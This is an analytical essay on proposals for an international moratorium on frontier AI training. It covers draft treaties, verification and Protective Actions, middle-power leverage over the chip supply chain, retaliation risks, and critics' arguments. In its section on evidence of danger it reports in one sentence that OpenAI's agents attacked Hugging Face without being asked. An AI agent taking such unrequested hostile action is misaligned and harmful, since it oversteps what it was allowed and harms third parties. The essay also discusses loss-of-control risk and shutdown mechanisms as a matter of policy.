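An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act by consensus, and either government could veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could lower the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what Scher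 and colleagues call Protective Actions.

Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a government would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But any single member with credible evidence could act without the Council's permission, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The acting government would have to explain its action publicly, limit itself to stopping the AI work and annex no territory. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

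Governments could take the same measures against countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues defend including force in the text because they think states would use it anyway against a threat this serious, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. They also think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. The exit terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, since only the other country would be strong enough to insist on them.

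### Plans that stop short of a ban

Two earlier proposals use some of the same mechanisms but would let frontier training continue under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect the largest data centres. The agency would also help other countries share in the benefits of AI. National regulators would assess the risks of each frontier training run before it starts and might in time refuse permission for dangerous ones.

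Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries to take part by barring its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified. A country that later met the standards could buy again. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not keep up with the frontier for long on a stockpile.

This form of enforcement demands much less of governments than inspecting or attacking foreign data centres, and the United States and its allies already practise it through export controls. It also needs few participants. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But like the export controls, it would not stop training on chips already installed, so the chip agreement alone would enforce a moratorium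 slowly.

Belfield thinks the proposed agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China than be run jointly by both powers, because of their general rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and fears of espionage. Starting without China would be easier but would leave out the second-largest developer of frontier AI. Belfield replies that the export controls already deny China advanced chips, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. Belfield also expects complaints about hierarchy because the agreement, like the NPT, would separate countries allowed a dangerous technology from those denied it. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might resent this most.

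In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a treaty that would have to include the United States and China. Government AI safety institutes would set a training-compute threshold, and developers above it would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to pause its development. Crossing this threshold would only trigger oversight, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban training above their upper limit.

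A government could sign this treaty more easily, because nothing stops until someone finds a danger. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can't certify a model as safe, and that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. When they wrote, China had no official national safety institute. A pause might therefore depend on each country's officials ruling against their own companies. Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally to waiting for evidence of danger, because by the time a test finds a catastrophic capability, the model already exists.

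### Each leader's veto

Scher and colleagues' own plan would still let the United States and China, the two countries most capable of building frontier models, judge their own compliance. Both Council members have to approve a challenge inspection, so each can block one on its own territory. Each can also block a finding that it has broken the agreement. A smaller country in the agreement could ask for an inspection in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia, but the host government could block it. The Council's procedures would therefore bind every country in the agreement except the United States and China.

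Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, using their own intelligence agencies, rather than rely on the Council to police its own members. The technical staff would have to pass on everything they learned. Monitoring of registered data centres would be continuous and would not need a fresh vote. Either government could also take Protective Actions against the other without asking the Council.

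This answer is coherent and has precedents in the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side checked on the other. But it works best for declared data centres, where inspectors are already present. Challenge inspections are meant for undeclared ones, and a leader could veto them. A refusal would arouse suspicion without proving a violation. The remaining threat would be sabotage or an attack by one nuclear power on another, and a government might reasonably doubt that its rival would go that far over an unconfirmed data centre.

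Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. Each government could install switches in the other's clusters to shut them down permanently, or both could keep their main AI infrastructure in third countries able to seize it. These measures would weaken the veto, but each government would have to give another country the power to disable one of its most valuable industries.

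### A limit below existing models

The 10^24 FLOP limit would prohibit training new models with as much compute as some that developers have already released openly. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies outside the small group at the frontier.

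Scher and colleagues' main reply is that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. They compare governments to a driver in fog who knows a cliff is ahead but not how far, and who should brake at once. They also expect better algorithms to make a 10^24-FLOP model more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, which in November 2025 they imagined as one to two years away. People could keep using existing models under the agreement. They add that countries have accepted limits below their current holdings before, as when the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

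Uncertainty is a good reason for a low limit, but it does not show that 10^24 is low enough, and MIRI admits that this figure would be a gamble too. The freeze would also let companies keep their best existing models while nobody could lawfully train better ones. A Chinese government a few months behind might see this as a way to keep China in second place. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of the agreement, so each government could object that the freeze favours the other.

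Existing models have also become a problem. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that an AI able to automate much of AI research would make it necessary to control how models are used too, through more invasive measures. If Amodei is right about AI's growing part in building its successors, governments that adopted the draft now would probably have to supervise how people use the strongest models, and the draft does not fully provide for that.

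### Two governments policing everyone else

A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with slightly more than 10^22 FLOP would face a cost of about $10,000 at MIRI's prices. If Brazil had joined the agreement, the university would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. The American and Chinese governments could amend the agreement between themselves, while Brazil could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. If Brazil had stayed out, it could not buy AI chips from members and might face sanctions or worse.

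Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects where power over AI already lies. They expect other countries with leverage to negotiate for seats and take no position on which ones should get them, although MIRI wrote in a later summary that the Council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the United States and China alone. They accept that a government could abuse powers to track researchers and watch data centres, and suggest narrow legal mandates and transparency as safeguards. They think having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence.

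That comparison is persuasive only to readers who also expect that superintelligence is close and that a private company will probably build it. The reply about power explains why the United States and China need seats on the Council, but its main reason for keeping the Council small is speed. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have a strong claim to seats, because their companies would have to turn away customers under rules their governments could not vote on.

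## The case for an agreement led by other countries

If the United States and China led a moratorium, the countries that make the chips would have to bargain for a role in it afterwards. They could instead write the first agreement themselves, together with other middle powers (countries besides the United States and China that have real diplomatic or economic influence). An agreement could also begin at the United Nations, where any member can propose a text.

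The main reason to start early is that agreements take a long time to prepare. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took another four years to enter into force. Middle powers could settle in advance how to count a training run's FLOP, what a data centre must report and who trains the inspectors. If a serious accident later persuaded the US or Chinese government to support a moratorium, it could join an existing agreement within months.

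A draft written by other countries might also ease the leading countries' distrust of each other. Each would probably accept a third country's text and inspectors more readily than its rival's. China may not regard a NATO member such as Norway as neutral, so a credible group would also need countries like Singapore, Kenya or South Africa.

Middle powers would give up less under a moratorium than the leading AI countries, because few of them have a company near the frontier. They would suffer from an AI catastrophe as much as anyone, without having had a say in the decision to risk it. But if a country has no frontier training, its own laws can't stop training elsewhere. An agreement among such countries would restrain frontier developers only if its members had leverage over the two countries where most of the training happens.

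### What governments have asked for

Since September 2025, governments, the United Nations and campaigners have launched five prominent initiatives for international control of frontier AI, none of which includes a call to ban training.

The Call for Control has the most governments behind it. Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president Alexander Stubb launched it on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published that day by the President of the Republic of Finland, lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. At that point the United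 States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
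3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The third request comes closest to a moratorium, because an institution able to verify standards could one day verify a limit on training. But the leaders ask only that states explore the idea, and the states would meet after a model had crossed the threshold. Testing before deployment likewise leaves a developer free to train the model first. Although these requests stop short of a moratorium, the United States rejected any push to regulate AI during the same General Assembly, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

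Canada's prime minister Mark Carney, one of the signatories, also wants a global technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate financial regulation. Its members agree on standards and review one another's progress, but the board can't make binding rules. A similar technology board could recommend a limit on training, which each government would then have to pass into law. American and Chinese authorities have belonged to the financial board from the start, so its record doesn't show how well such a board would work without them.

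Canada has been promoting the idea for months without announcing a design. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Carney met Xi Jinping on 17 November and the next day urged governments at the APEC summit in Shenzhen to coordinate their oversight of AI. The Canadian account of the meeting with Xi mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

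The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

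One promise in the Paris Call does concern training. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". Inspectors enforcing a moratorium would want such mechanisms, but under the Paris Call the developer decides when to use them, because the signatories set no common risk limits. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The signatories also promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The authorities that matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the US government is not a party to the declaration. The published French and Dutch versions list verification among the immediate priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

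On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He did not ask for a limit on training, though governments could include one in the framework. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The UN's powers are poorly suited to imposing a moratorium. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over American or Chinese objections, but it can't bind anyone. The Security Council can bind every country, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says that members can propose resolutions at any time and form coalitions on urgent problems. But he expects no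 material change from the UN in the short run, and he calls persuading the US government to invest in it "an extremely uphill task". Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the UN to focus on problems that cross borders, e.g. by detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would be useful groundwork for a moratorium and would need much less agreement.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the oldest of the five initiatives, has the nearest deadline. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, they have not done so. A red line here is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would prohibit under all circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as have more than 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.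 The organisers, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, suggest possible red lines, such as giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches, but the campaign endorses no particular ones. Governments could therefore choose to ban training, but the signatories have not asked for this.

Researchers and campaigners wrote the draft treaties that would ban training above a limit, such as those by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues. Governments have followed up their own declarations with smaller steps. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Norway and Britain also agreed to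 explore sharing methods for testing advanced models. The statement creates no legal obligations, and the first area of cooperation it lists is computing infrastructure. Like most middle powers, Norway and Britain want more AI capacity as well as safer AI, so they are unlikely to sponsor a training ban unless their priorities change.

### What other countries could withhold

A few middle powers have leverage over frontier developers because they provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can quickly replace. The table shows what each country could withhold and what it has signed.

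| Country | What it could withhold | Call for Control (21 September) | Paris Call (10 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines, parts and servicing | Signed | Signed |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Signed | Not listed |
| Japan | Photoresist and coating machines | Not listed | Signed |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Not listed | Not listed |
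| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of leading AI chips | Not listed | Not listed |

Germany belongs in the table because ASML buys the mirrors for its EUV machines from Zeiss and the high-powered lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Together the Dutch and German governments could probably stop production of new EUV machines. Most other signatories of the Call for Control have no comparable power over the chip supply.

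Taiwan and South Korea could affect developers fastest, because a developer would notice missing chips or memory within weeks or months. Neither was on either list. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it would have no seat in an institution built on the third request in the Call for Control, although its factories matter most. Withholding EUV machines would take much longer to affect developers, since TSMC already has many of them. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would work faster.

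Even a complete halt in chip deliveries would not stop frontier training. If OpenAI put all the capacity it had in December 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, into a single 90-day training run at 40% of the rated speed, the run would use:

1.7 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 5,000 times the upper limit in Miotti's treaty. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to train on all its chips, but training on a tenth of them would still exceed the limit 500-fold. Suppliers can't enforce a low training limit against a country that already has millions of chips.

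The suppliers could, however, seriously disrupt the developers' plans. If total installed capacity doubles every nine months, as the capacity sold each quarter does, a nine-month halt in deliveries would leave developers with half the capacity they had expected. Companies that have borrowed or sold shares on the promise of rapid growth would be hurt long before they ran out of chips. The suppliers' leverage is therefore better suited to getting the two governments to negotiate than to enforcing a limit.

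An embargo would also hit American developers harder than Chinese ones, because the Americans get nearly all their chips from the supply chain in the table, while Chinese developers could fall back on domestic chips. The Dutch have already used much of their leverage over China by withholding EUV machines, and their remaining leverage is mainly parts and service for the older machines that Chinese chipmakers depend on. An embargo meant to restrain both countries could therefore narrow the American lead, and Washington would likely treat it as a favour to Beijing.

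Governments of large markets could bar models whose developers had broken a training limit. The European Union is the obvious candidate, since its Commission signed the Call for Control and it already regulates AI models sold in Europe. An American developer would lose revenue from European customers but could keep training models and selling them elsewhere. A Chinese developer with few European customers would lose even less. European companies would lose access to the best models, so the embargo might become unpopular in Europe before it changed what foreign developers did.

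Host countries could refuse new data centres or close existing ones. This would affect only the roughly 18% of recent AI computing capacity that is outside the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates could refuse more capacity than most, but its plans depend on importing American chips. Lokshin found that costs differ little between countries, so developers could also go elsewhere without paying much more.

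### How the proposals would bring in the leaders

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Miotti and co-authors, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for using this leverage. Member countries would give up dangerous AI research and let one another verify that they had. They would restrict outsiders' access to the goods and expertise needed for AI development, and impose penalties on any country that continued dangerous research. The more countries joined, the more the United States or China would lose by staying out. As a last resort, members would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to every other country, and prepare to defend themselves against it.

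The plan's main advantage over Scher and colleagues' draft is that it can start without the consent of the countries leading AI development. But the first members would face retaliation when the coalition is small and its pressure on those countries is weakest. The Netherlands, for instance, would have little reason to cut off American customers if only Moldova and Iceland had joined.

Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring nobody to withhold anything until certain suppliers had all accepted, for example the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and a few of them, including the United States and China, have kept it from doing so for three decades. A shorter list would reduce the problem, but any supplier on it could still be bribed or threatened into staying out. Miotti's earlier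 draft would take effect after any two ratifications, but the leaders could ignore it.

Middle powers could in principle apply Belfield's condition, that only countries with certified rules may buy advanced chips, to the United States. But they would then have to enforce it without the help of the country that designs most of the chips and has the most experience enforcing export controls.

Supplier countries could use their leverage more modestly, within an agreement led by the United States and China. If they settled on common terms beforehand, they would be much better placed to claim seats on the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft than if each negotiated alone. They could also ask for challenge inspections that neither leader can block, in return for cutting off chips to holdouts. This seems to be the most promising role for middle powers, though it depends on Washington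 and Beijing wanting an agreement.

### Retaliation

The supplier countries are unusually vulnerable to the countries they would have to pressure. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their defence. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the American government could stop their production almost as easily as the Dutch or German government could.

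Recent disputes suggest how quickly a middle power might give way. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. The sums involved were tiny compared with the value of the AI industry. The United States also imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and several of its judges after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, although the court sits in the Netherlands and most American allies belong to it.

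China has also used trade to put pressure on Europe. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order in November. China's hold over rare earths would let it put similar pressure on Japanese, Korean or German manufacturers.

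None of these cases involved a threat as large as the one supporters of a moratorium fear, and governments have accepted large economic losses when they believed their security required it. A coalition could also share the costs, for example by compensating ASML or SK Hynix for lost sales. Still, the governments with real leverage would have to fear AI more than they fear losing American protection, and nothing in the documents they have signed so far suggests that they do.

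### Agreements that began without the leaders

The closest precedent for this kind of diplomacy is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Canada started the negotiations and Norway hosted the final round, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. More than 160 countries eventually joined, legal trade in the mines almost disappeared, and for years the United States largely kept to the ban without signing it. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all signatories of the Call for Control, had left the treaty by early 2026 because of the threat from Russia, a non-member.

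A landmine ban that only some countries join still does a lot of good, because each mine that isn't laid is one fewer that can hurt someone. But if the danger from AI comes from the first model to pass some level of capability, one developer outside a training moratorium could undo the restraint of all the others. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons is an even less encouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed country has joined it, although it has been in force since January 2021.

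The Chemical Weapons Convention offers more hope, because its members did put pressure on a hesitant United States. They had agreed to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. Hungary's ratification in October 1996, the 65th, started a 180-day countdown to entry into force. American chemical companies, worried about losing foreign sales, lobbied for ratification, and the US Senate approved the convention five days before the deadline. Russia ratified later that year. Amadori and co-authors hope for something similar with AI. But the United States had helped negotiate the convention and had decided years earlier to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the deadline hurried a government that already agreed with the aim.

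Standards from a single large market can also reach foreign developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, although Meta refused. Signing made it simpler for the companies to show that they complied with a law they would face in Europe anyway, and it didn't require them to give up a model. Most of the requests in the Call for Control are of this kind, and middle powers could probably secure many of them without US help.

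## The case against an enforced international moratorium

Several critics of a training ban want the same testing, audits and incident reports proposed in the Call for Control. Some oppose any halt to AI progress, some only a worldwide halt, and some only a halt that starts now.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes any halt. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro responds to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. House Speaker Mike Johnson also rejects a moratorium and says AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US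 AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei objects to the timing of a moratorium. He compares today's frontier models to aircraft, which governments test and certify. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, but he does not want governments to adopt them early.

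In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries most about a tightly enforced worldwide ban. He would rather a leading developer use some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs briefly, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

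### A rival that cheats

Castro argues that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so an American ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage. This is a strong objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, which binds only Americans. Opponents who use it against an international agreement also have to show that a rival would sign and then cheat.

The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* gives a reason to expect countries to cheat on a moratorium. Game theorists have shown that rivals can cooperate when they expect to keep dealing with each other, because a cheat gains once and then loses the benefits of future cooperation. Nuclear deterrence in the Cold War worked this way. But a country that built superintelligence first might gain so much power that nobody could punish it afterwards, in which case the threat of punishment would not deter cheating.

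Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that a cheat also risks losing control of what it builds. They model two countries that each choose to race or pause, and assume that a country that races has a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simplified calculation shows how the argument works. Take two equally capable rivals, and value a safe victory at 1 and defeat at 0. Let C be the harm from catastrophe on the same scale. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. Suppose a country that races alone always gets there first. Its expected payoff is:

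0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 2.3. A government that considers catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good would keep to the pause if it expected its rival to do the same. If the loser still got benefits worth 0.3, C would need to exceed only about 1.3. But a government that put the risk at 2% instead of 15% would keep racing unless C exceeded 24.

The reply therefore works only for governments that already take the danger seriously. Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, though they think rising concern about AI is creating more. They also find that the temptation to race is strongest when the rivals are nearly level, as the United States and China seem to be. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,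 says that any country that understood the threat would want to join. That is probably true of a government that shared Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster, but few governments do.

A country that paused alone might also take longer to be caught than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes using such a period for a conditional pause. A leading company would stop its capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else paused. This would limit the company's losses, but a rival could make the pause fail just by continuing its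 own work.

### Delayed cures and lost income

ITIF expects more capable AI to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

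His simplest model assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the risk that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom concludes that if safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay before launch is often a few years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress.

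The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33%. The model also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his earlier finding that very long delays could be justified if future generations also count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's conclusion even from the standpoint of someone alive now. At 58, he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65.

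A training ban would also delay fewer cures than the daily death toll suggests. About 62 million people would die during a one-year pause, but the pause would cause only the deaths that models trained in that year would have prevented. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and Scher and colleagues' draft allows for medical exceptions. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to prepare for more candidates and accept some AI simulations in place of experiments. Those reforms could speed up treatments during a pause. They would not replace discoveries that only a better model could make, so a decades-long moratorium would be much harder to defend on these grounds than a two-year one.

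### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom warns that governments would need a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) objects to the restrictions on research in particular, and argues that a ban would break with an American tradition of protecting "the freedom to think and innovate".

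Surveillance would probably grow over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that as algorithms improve, the cluster size inspectors need to monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year. Their limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than 1 after three. Governments could avoid monitoring single chips by restricting research on better algorithms, but then they would have to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction can be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be broad within AI.

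Supporters of a moratorium have a better answer to the surveillance objection, which is that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as training. Barnett thinks it would be far less burdensome to avoid training such models. Someone who fears surveillance but expects dangerous models soon might therefore prefer inspections of a few thousand data centres now. This reasoning does not apply to someone who doubts that such models are coming.

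Bostrom points out that a national moratorium with an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. An international agreement that also covered military projects and had effective inspections might avoid this. But it would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, so he fears that a temporary ban could become permanent. Officials who were neither old nor ill would benefit personally from waiting, and each new group might postpone the restart again.

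In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers the risk of a very long halt low because people would not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters expect. Governments could reduce the risk further by setting an end date, so that extending the ban would require new consent. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date.

### A jump when the pause ends

During a pause on training, companies could keep building data centres and researchers could keep improving algorithms, leaving developers with far greater resources when it ended. Bostrom expects that this could cause explosive advances, riskier than steady progress, in a world with no experience of intermediate models. In an extreme case, the pause might last until people could build dangerous AI on consumer hardware.

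Gan's model gives a sense of scale. Computing capacity doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as an example, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Over five years:

Growth in computing capacity: 2^10 = 1,024-fold

Growth in research speed: √1,024 = 32-fold

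If the countries resumed with models of the same capability and the same share of chips for research, they would advance 32 times as fast as when they stopped.

Chip growth also makes cheating more attractive while the pause lasts. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it waited two years, chip growth would cut that to less than six months. The leader would therefore have to pay for more monitoring to detect a breach sooner. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions about what each country stands to gain.

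The best reply to the objection about a jump is to limit chips and research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues' draft would. A cap on chip production would also slow the growth that makes cheating more attractive in Gan's model. Governments could raise the training limit in steps when the pause ended. These measures would make a jump less likely, but a government could fully answer the objection only by making the moratorium more expensive and more intrusive. Capping chip production would leave less computing power for hospitals and businesses that only want to use AI, and restricting research would add to the surveillance that Bostrom fears.

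### The evidence of danger

Castro considers AI's benefits tangible and many of its worst risks speculative. In December 2025 ITIF described current AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, which undercuts that description. But the case for a worldwide ban depends on much greater dangers than this attack, such as human extinction.

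In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect it to transform society in the way electricity did. In a later note on Anthropic's data about AI doing AI research, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI does not by itself automate the whole process or speed up progress. At many companies AI writes nearly all the code, yet they still need software engineers, and it is unclear how much their customers have gained. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is hardest to specify, which will slow progress and help them stay in control.

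In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds to the view of AI as normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity in which AI improves itself with no people involved. He considers this closed-loop self-improvement a more important and practical target for regulation than training compute. A government that agreed with him might ban it and leave large training runs legal. Such a ban would be harder to check than a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips from outside but would have to observe the research itself.

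Supporters of a moratorium reply that evidence of catastrophe may come too late to be useful. Scher and colleagues say there is no reliable way to predict when models will develop dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* quotes a December 2025 warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The warning shows that serious researchers consider the danger possible, but not how likely it is. Grace thinks this uncertainty favours stopping, since regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little. That follows if the risk is near 15%, but is much less clear if it is a small fraction of 1%.

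Others accept the danger but would pause later. According to Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, they think that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before it reaches human level, and that human-level AI could help with safety research. Bostrom also thinks extra time is worth most late in development, when researchers have the actual system to test. Dickens, who wants to pause as soon as possible, expects a later pause to be harder to achieve. Waiting also requires governments to recognise the right moment, and Barnett's list of irreversible losses suggests that they could easily miss it. Scher and colleagues would let governments introduce the agreement they propose in stages, which could start with registering chips and training inspectors. This would meet part of the argument for waiting, because the ban itself would come later.

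### Keeping democracies ahead

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten chip controls, prevent the distillation of American models and promote American AI abroad. Amodei's June essay also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and he hopes all eventually will.

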